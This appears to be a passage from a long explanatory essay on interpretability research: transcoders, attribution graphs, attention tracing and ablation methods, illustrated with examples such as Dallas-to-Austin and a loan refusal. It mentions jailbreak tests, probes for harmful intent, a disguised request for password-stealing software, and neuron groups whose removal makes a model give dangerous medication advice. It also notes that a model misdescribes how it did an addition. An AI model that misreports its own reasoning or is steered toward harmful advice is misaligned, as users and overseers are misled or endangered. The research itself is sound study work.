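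When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept tends to reappear in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1. The result is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the concept over several layers, the cross-layer transcoder hides this.

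Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The last three rows of the table describe the largest transcoder for each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the smallest and largest transcoders | 300,000 and 10 million | 300,000 and 30 million |
| Training text | about 3 billion tokens | about 16 billion tokens |
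| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

By one estimate, training 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,844 hours on one H100 processor.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features that are numbered but not named. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active, some on which it is weakly active, and the output tokens it directly promotes or suppresses. A person or a language model then writes a short description. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Features in early layers are often easy to label because they respond to particular words, and so are features in late layers that promote particular tokens. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labeling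 them may also require looking at what they connect to.

Some labels are barely usable. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists a feature from the open model Qwen3-32B with the machine-written label "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle". Either the feature mixes unrelated concepts or the label is wrong. Mixed features do occur. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how their 18-layer model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, one feature they assigned to Jordan was more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan.

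Labels that sound sensible can also be wrong. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could run every sum and see exactly when each feature was active. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because of what followed it in the example passages. The tests showed that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, whereas a feature for sums ending in 5 would also respond to 7 + 8. The wrong label described an intermediate step as the answer, so an explanation that used it would have left out how the model got there.

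They made many mistakes of this kind. They also had trouble telling whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or those inputs were just common in the example text. Nobody can list every possible loan application, so similar errors in a feature labelled "unreliable borrower" would be much harder to find.

### Features that are too narrow, and activity with no feature

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A feature that meant "say 'during'" should have been active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some of them. The features became less general as the transcoder grew, which researchers call feature splitting.

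Splitting can lead to absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. The general feature then has gaps. For example, a feature for US cities might leave out New York and Los Angeles. In the lending case, a feature for missed payments might stay at 0 on "missed one card payment" because a narrower feature for card payments covers that phrase. An analyst who checked only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the missed payment. Ameisen and colleagues often work around this by grouping related features by hand, but the grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

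Some of the model's activity matches no feature and is left over as reconstruction error. In one test, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, with the capital letters and wording scrambled to disguise the request. The model refused, but nearly everything that mattered at the scrambled words was reconstruction error, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. The request was unlike typical training text. A transcoder is likely to do badly on such inputs, which are also ones a developer might particularly want explained.

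### Tests on practical tasks

Researchers can check whether features are useful, but not whether they are correct, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested usefulness in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They kept some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) out of training and used them as the test.

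*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* compared probes that used only a few autoencoder features with ordinary linear probes, which give each number in the activation vector a learned weight and add up the results. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, and the autoencoder probes coped less well with new jailbreaks. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe that used only a few features seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. They made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

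Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Probes built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler methods. The features at first looked promising for finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods gave similar results. The team adds in its summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is for such tasks.

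These results are evidence against using features as detectors, but weaker evidence against using them to explain outputs. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of, and it can show that information about harmful intent is present without showing that the model used it. An autoencoder can suggest concepts nobody was looking for. Still, if a few features miss information that a simple probe finds, an explanation that uses only those features may miss it too.

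### The return to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that neurons can give explanations as compact as autoencoder features do. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on grammar, for example whether it continues "The parents" with "are" or "is", and measured the logit difference between the two options. They ranked neurons by attribution score, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the logit difference. Setting only those 200 to their averages had nearly the same effect as setting every neuron to its average.

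Two choices by Arora and colleagues accounted for the difference. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the numbers in the MLP's output, which mix many neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, and the sets they needed were about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed for the given prompt and needs only one backward pass. Because neurons are already part of the model, using them also leaves no reconstruction error and requires no extra training.

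Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons. But they selected neurons by how strongly each was activated, and Arora and colleagues note that the comparison did not keep the tracing method the same while switching between neurons and features.

Someone still has to name the neurons in a compact set before the set can explain an output. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. One of the two neurons in their "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Houston. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

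Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* addresses the naming problem. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition and now thinks they misread it. The essay counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

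Cammarata calls the new figures preliminary and says they depend on how strictly one defines a single job and how many weak activations one counts. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as natural growth from one starting point. That may be how the neuron developed, but an analyst explaining one output still has to find out which of the three the neuron responded to.

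In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to 0 raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's written description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, since even a description as broad as "finance" would separate loan applications from most other writing. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

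Their sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. By comparison, the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 features active per token, but it reproduces the model much less accurately.

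These counts cover everything a model does to predict ordinary text. The 200 neurons in the grammar test only had to account for the choice between two verb forms, which is closer to explaining a single output, so both findings can be true. inneratom-ai's test also didn't measure whether the neurons have clear meanings, and the group had not yet checked Cammarata's 90% estimate. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that interpretability research set out to explain unexpected and harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It is uncertain how far results from ordinary text apply to those situations.

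Most of this work names a neuron by what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) looks at what each neuron adds to the output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output toward the token "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, and the automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

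Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because the same neuron could still contribute different concepts on different prompts, but it is more relevant to explaining a single output. They also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are still spread across neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so an analyst can interpret them but may have to list many.

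Neurons have a similar weakness to autoencoder features when used as detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used no labelled examples to select neurons for detecting harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

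## Tracing the steps from prompt to output

Identifying the active features or neurons in a model doesn't show how they affected one another or the output. For example, "missed payment" and "unreliable borrower" could both be active on the bus driver's application without either affecting the word REFUSE. An attribution graph adds these connections for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and its arrows represent how much each node contributed to later ones. Ameisen and colleagues developed the version described below, which extends earlier work on transcoders by Dunefsky and colleagues.

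### Building a copy of the model from features

The analyst first builds a replacement model by swapping a trained cross-layer transcoder for the original model's MLPs. The transcoder reconstructs the MLP output at every layer, while the attention heads work as before. Each reconstruction is slightly wrong, and the errors build up because later layers work on the output of earlier ones.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model and the original had the same most likely next token. With their largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model, the two agreed on 50% of prompts. The team took the prompts from a public collection of text and kept only those for which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This filter removed easy predictions, so agreement would probably be higher on unfiltered text. The figure applies only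 to the small research model, and the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku reconstructs that model's activity less accurately.

A copy that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts can't be used as it stands to explain the original's answers. The analyst therefore corrects the copy for the one prompt under study, using values saved from a run of the original model:

- Error terms: at each layer and token position, the analyst adds back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction.
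- Frozen attention and normalisation: the analyst fixes the attention weights, and the factors the model uses to rescale its vectors, at their values from the original run.

The corrected copy, which Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the copy uses the same steps. The team compares the copy to an approximation of a curve near one point, which matches the curve at that point but can diverge from it farther away.

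Another reason to freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors is that everything between one feature and the next then consists of multiplying by fixed numbers and adding. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation threshold.

### Calculating the arrows

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: tokens of the prompt, active features, error terms and output logits. A feature that is active at three token positions appears as three nodes. The size of the arrow from a source feature s to a target t is

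edge from s to t = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation. The weight w_(s→t) adds up every route from the source to the target, either straight along the residual stream or through attention heads with their frozen weights. The arrows into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, since the transcoder can't account for them.

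In the lending case, suppose three features are active and the analyst wants to explain the logit difference of 1.6 between REFUSE and APPROVE. The activations and weights are invented.

| Source | Arrow to "unreliable borrower" | Arrow to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Missed payment", activation 4 | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 4 × 0.08 = 0.32 |
| "Recent move", activation 2 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 0 |
| "Unreliable borrower", activation 3 | none | 3 × 0.32 = 0.96 |
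| Error nodes | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.60 |

The calculation resembles gradient times input, but it is applied between internal features instead of between the prompt and the output. When an analyst applied gradient times input to the whole lending model, the scores summed to 0 even though the output had changed by 3. The arrows in a graph do sum to the correct total, because freezing makes every step between features linear.

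### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the analyst has to remove most of them. The pruning procedure ranks each node by its influence on the output over all routes, including indirect ones. It first ignores the signs of the arrows and converts those entering each node into shares that add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence over routes of every length is

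B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In the lending example, "unreliable borrower" supplies 0.96 of the 1.60 entering the output, or 60%, and "missed payment" supplies 20% directly. "Missed payment" also supplies two thirds of what enters "unreliable borrower". Its total influence is therefore 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.60. The recent move has an influence of 0.12, and the error nodes have 0.28. Because the procedure ignores signs, a feature that pushed strongly towards APPROVE would also rank high, and the analyst has to look at the arrows to see which way it pushed.

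With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of arrows about 500-fold, and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. They chose the thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable. For a prompt that asks the model to finish the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", the choice made a considerable difference:

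| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from non-error nodes in the graph, with pruned nodes counted as errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output through features. In one graph from the 18-layer model, for a sentence ending "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The analyst could find named inputs for most steps, but could not trace about two fifths of the influence back to the prompt.

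Pruned graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The analyst labels the remaining features and combines those with similar roles into groups, which Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. In a prompt that calls for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for that prompt, so the three form one group. The team tried several automatic grouping methods, but none covered every case it needed.

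### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

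The researchers grouped the features by what they did on this prompt. One feature responds to landmarks in central Texas, but they put it in a "say Austin" group because it strongly promotes the token "Austin". They put a feature for law and government in Texas in the "Texas" group, even though law has nothing to do with the question. The simplified graph has these connections:

- The "Dallas" features, with some contribution from "state", activate the "Texas" features.
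- The "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" group.
- A separate arrow runs from "Dallas" straight to "Austin".

The graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut, so an explanation that gave only "Dallas, Texas, Austin" would be incomplete.

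To check the graph against the original model, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activations to minus two times their normal values. When they inhibited the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features became less active but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the most likely answer had been Austin, at 98%, and that the top answers were now Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. The model still produced a state capital but not the one for Texas, as the graph predicted. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group led to continuations that weren't capitals.

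The researchers tested the middle step more directly by swapping in features from another prompt. They ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of "California" features. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from four other prompts.

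| Features that replaced "Texas" | Multiplier | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The swaps are strong evidence that the model represents the state separately and that later steps use it to find a capital, since a memorised sentence about Dallas could not produce Constantinople. The multipliers of 8 call for some caution, because the model never has such strong activations on its own. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places other than US states may fit less naturally into the steps this prompt uses. The swaps also test only one of many links. Across whole graphs, Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much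 less well after many layers.

For other prompts, tracing revealed steps that nobody could have inferred from the answer. For 36 + 59, one route in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates that the sum is near 92 while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the 1. In a medical example, the model was asked which other symptom to check in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen. It answered visual disturbances. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and promoted the answer. Pregnancy contributed the most to activating these features, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers inhibited them, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

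A graph like this comes close to what the lender's engineer wants. It could show whether "missed payment" affected REFUSE directly or through an intermediate concept such as "unreliable borrower" or "cannot afford the repayments".

### How often tracing succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged success themselves and say the share is hard to quantify precisely. They also chose many of the prompts, so the share could be quite different for loan applications. The published cases come from the successful quarter, and even in those cases the findings capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

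The method tends to fail on several kinds of prompt. Each graph covers one output token, so it helps little when the reasoning spans several paragraphs and no single token is decisive. The team had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and longer prompts also produce graphs that are harder to follow. A real loan application could easily exceed that length, and a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers adds many more tokens. Each step of tracing also loses some information, so the method works less well on long internal chains than on short ones.

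### Attention: what moved, but not why

Because the analyst freezes the attention weights, the graph shows that an attention head moved information from one word to another, but not why it moved information between those two words.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. The main connections in the graph run from the tokens at option B to the answer "B". This is accurate, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model identified 1945 as the right year. They report that this gap makes the graph essentially useless for many prompts. A graph of the bus driver's refusal could have the same fault if it led from "missed" to REFUSE without showing why the attention heads attended to "missed" rather than to anything else in her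 application.

Part of this gap closed in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that each head calculates for a pair of positions:

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q is the vector at the position that receives information, x_k is the vector at a position that could supply it, and W_QK is a table of learned numbers belonging to the head. If both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

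contribution of features i and j = a_i × b_j × (v_iᵀ W_QK u_j)

Here a_i and b_j are the activations of the two features, and v_i and u_j are their directions. Other terms cover constant offsets and reconstruction error. The analyst sorts the terms by size to see which feature pairs made the head attend where it did. A second calculation gives each head's share of every arrow in the graph, so the analyst knows which heads to examine.

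In the multiple-choice question, a fairly small set of heads carried the information about option B. These heads attend to tokens where a "correct answer" feature is active, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by weakening the feature at option B and adding it at option A or C, and they consider the mechanism confirmed. They could trace the "correct answer" feature back one more step, to features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the phrase "end of World War II" in the question. Error nodes hid the rest. The new method therefore explains how the model found the option marked as correct, but only partly explains how that option came to be marked.

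The method can also contradict a reasonable guess about how a model works. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and other heads do so when they don't match. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

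These improvements have drawbacks. When two transcoder features are many layers apart, there are too many possible routes through attention heads to list. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders at every layer, which limits each arrow to a single step. However, this makes the steps through the MLPs nonlinear, so their scores may hold only for the prompt being studied. The attention weights also depend on competition between positions. The method gives scores for the positions that lost, but someone still has to examine them by hand to find out why.

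### Error nodes: where the trail ends

In the graph for the scrambled request for password-stealing software, the arrows into the refusal features lead back almost entirely to error nodes, which have no incoming arrows to follow. The graph shows that the scrambled words contributed to the refusal, but not what the model detected in them.

Error nodes at least appear in the graph, so the analyst can see how much is missing and decide not to trust the result. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* acknowledges that even its featured graphs contain significant contributions from error nodes. Nothing in a graph shows that the reasons for attention are missing, so the multiple-choice graph would look complete to someone who didn't know they had been left out.

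### Suppressed features: names the model recognises

A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Ordinary attribution graphs leave out inactive features, since a transcoder has tens of millions of features and nearly all are inactive on any one prompt. If something in the application suppressed a "reliable customer" feature that would otherwise have led to approval, that feature would be missing from the graph.

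Lindsey and colleagues came across this when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to familiar and unfamiliar names. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". Asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. One might expect the unfamiliar name to trigger the apology. The graphs suggest that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and that a familiar name switches it off:

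- For Michael Jordan, features for the player activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group.
- For Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the group, so the model declines to answer.

A graph of the word "Basketball" would normally leave out the "can't answer" features, because they are inactive or only weakly active. The researchers found them by comparing the two prompts and looking for features that were active in one of them. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a sport, most often chess (51%), and the probability of a refusal fell from 99.7% to 9%.

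The same mechanism may explain some false answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

In one case, the graph implied that activating the "unknown name" features on the Michael Jordan prompt would lead to a refusal, but the model kept answering "Basketball". Many of the other changes worked only when they were very strong, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

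Comparing prompts could also work in the lending case. The analyst could run the bus driver's application and an otherwise identical one with no missed payment, then look for features that are active only in the second. But the analyst would need to suspect beforehand which detail matters, and Ameisen and colleagues designed their graphs partly so that analysts could explore without a specific suspicion. They suggest that analysts could instead disable active features one at a time and see which inactive ones become active.

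### Automatic descriptions and open tools

Labelling and grouping take most of an analyst's time, and two researchers could do them differently. Arora and colleagues' neuron-based method needs no transcoder and leaves no error nodes. However, it still freezes attention, and the team grouped the neurons for the Dallas question by hand.

Arora, Wu and colleagues automated that part in *ADAG* (April 2026). Their system traces the important neurons and lists, for each one, how much every prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. These lists replace the usual collection of passages on which a neuron is most active. The researchers found that, except in the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens weren't enough to explain why a neuron was active.

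The system then puts neurons with similar lists in the same group. If A is the similarity of two neurons' input lists and C that of their output lists, with negative values set to 0, their overall similarity on a prompt is

2 × A × C / (A + C)

Two neurons with A = 0.9 and C = 0.1 get 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer therefore tend to fall into different groups. A language model writes candidate descriptions of each group. A second model uses each description to predict the numbers in the lists, and the system keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

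The comparison with human work used eight groups that people had already made for the Dallas prompt. The scores are correlations between the predicted and actual numbers, so a perfect score would be 1.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| Language model | 0.774 | 0.812 |

The language model did about as well as the expert on inputs and better on outputs. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers counted only the best of its 20 attempts for each group and picked that attempt by the same score used in the comparison.

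They then ran the whole system on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no human labels. Before any change, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to 0 reduced that probability to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Disabling a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. These effects fit the labels and resemble what people had found by hand. Disabling most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers. A person still had to choose the number of groups, in this case 64.

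A harder test involved a prompt that sometimes gets the same model to give dangerous medical advice. The user is in a rush, has five pills left and can't remember which to take, and the model may recommend taking all five. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 variants of the prompt. Setting one group of 13 neurons, labelled "pills safety redirect", to 0 raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Setting another group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", to 0 eliminated the harmful answers. The researchers think this second group handles following instructions in general. Its label described where it was active on these prompts but not its wider role, so anyone relying on the label would have misunderstood why the change worked.

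Much of the software is public. Ameisen and colleagues released their interface for exploring graphs under an open licence, and the code for both neuron-based systems is on GitHub. In 2025, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues published circuit-tracer, a library for finding feature circuits.

### Which models, and at what cost

| Model | Size | Units in the graph | Traced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research model | 18 layers | Transcoder features | Ameisen and colleagues |
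| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | Transcoder features, later autoencoder features | Lindsey and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion parameters | Neurons | Arora and colleagues |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion parameters | Neurons | Arora and colleagues |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 90 times as many as Qwen3 32B. A lender that rents a closed model would depend on the model's provider for a trace.

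Making graphs out of features first requires training a transcoder, the step that takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor, and that a larger one for Gemma 2 9B would take far longer. The same transcoder can then be used for every prompt. Each graph takes more computation when more features are active, because calculating the arrows into each feature takes a backward pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a hundred-token prompt has about 23,500. Analysts can save time by starting at the output and following only the most influential nodes. The neuron-based method scores all the neurons in a single backward pass.

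Once the transcoder exists, labour costs more than computing. According to Lindsey and colleagues, when the method works, a trained analyst can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking the result with interventions can take longer. At one hour per graph, a lender that refused 1,000 applicants a day would need about 125 analysts working eight-hour days to trace one output token per refusal.

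## Testing an explanation by changing the model's internal state

An attribution graph describes a corrected copy of the model, so it remains a hypothesis about the original until someone changes an activation in the original and checks whether the predicted effect occurs.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes a case in which only such a test could show which of two features affected the answer. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two transcoder features for "green" were active on the same token. They had similar example passages and promoted similar words. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other did not change it. When the prompt instead asked for the hex code of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

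The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and random guessing gives 0.5, Opus averaged 0.457 when it had only the example passages. Its average improved to 0.355 when it also had the tokens each feature promotes and the later features each one connects to, but even these fuller descriptions were a poor substitute for running the experiment.

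### Four replacement values

Anyone who removes an activation has to put another value in its place. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, uses four replacements, which answer different questions:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. It tests whether the output depends on the part being active at all.
- Mean ablation uses the part's average over a separate set of prompts. It tests whether the output depends on how far the activation is from its usual value.
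- Resampling uses the value the part has on some other prompt. It tests whether the part carries anything that distinguishes the two prompts.
- Patching uses the value from a prompt chosen for a particular difference, such as the Louvre in place of the Colosseum. It tests whether that difference affects the output through this part.

Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 4 on the bus driver's application, and each adds 0.3 times its activation to the logit difference. The first neuron is at 4 on every application. The second is at 4 only when an application mentions a missed payment, and the third only when it mentions a recent move; both are otherwise at 0. A quarter of applications mention a missed payment, and a quarter mention a recent move. The table shows how much the logit difference falls when an analyst replaces one neuron's activation.

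| Replacement value | Constant neuron | Missed-payment neuron | Recent-move neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average over all applications | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value from an applicant with neither phrase | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Value from her own application with every payment made | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes the three neurons look equally important, and only the patch in the last row singles out the one that carries information about the missed payment. The constant neuron affects the refusal, but it can't explain why the model refused her and approved someone else. It is also never at 0 on a real application, so the model may respond strangely when it is set to 0, as it can to blanked-out words.

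### When other parts compensate

Removing one part of a model can change what the other parts do. Suppose one attention head adds 1.2 to the bus driver's logit difference and a second head adds almost nothing. If an analyst removes the first head and the second then adds 0.9, the logit difference falls by only 0.3, and the analyst would credit the first head with a quarter of its actual contribution.

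Researchers use the term self-repair when other parts of a model compensate for an ablated part. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when an analyst ablates the primary ones. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for an ablated layer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Self-repair could explain this, but it could also be that many neurons supply the fact at the same time and none of them are backups.

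An analyst can measure the first head's direct effect by removing the head while holding all the other parts at their original values. The logit difference then falls by the full 1.2. The 0.3 is the head's total effect, which includes how the rest of the model responds to the removal. An account of how the model reached this refusal should include the direct effect, but an engineer who wants to know whether deleting the head would stop such refusals needs the total effect.

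### The Lion King demonstration

Cammarata's essay on neurons describes an experiment on Qwen3-32B. The model gets a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, and correctly answers "Scar", the villain who kills Simba's father. Goodfire used an attribution graph to find a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. When it removed them, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When it instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

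The comparison with random neurons shows that damage of this size doesn't usually change the answer. The new answer, "Simba", also fits a two-step account in which the model first identifies Simba and then works out who killed his father. Removing the group would have stopped the model after the first step. But smaller models often make this mistake without any intervention. When Yavuz gave three of them two-step questions, their typical error was to answer with the intermediate name, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Disrupting the second step in some unrelated way might therefore also produce "Simba".

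Yavuz points out that Goodfire doesn't report in its write-up how it chose the group's size, which replacement value it used, or what effect removing only some of the 18 neurons has. If the replacement value was zero, part of the effect could come from neurons that are just as active on other riddles. Yavuz regards these as open questions rather than faults, since Cammarata's broader argument doesn't depend on one example.

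### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

In November 2026, Yavuz, an engineer at a Turkish software company, studied these questions on groups of 12 neurons, small enough to test all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each group. The models had between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B was too large for the available hardware, so the study did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and neither confirms nor refutes the Lion King result.

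In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal most reduced the margin, the logit of the right option minus that of the wrong one. Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. Zeroing the group also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

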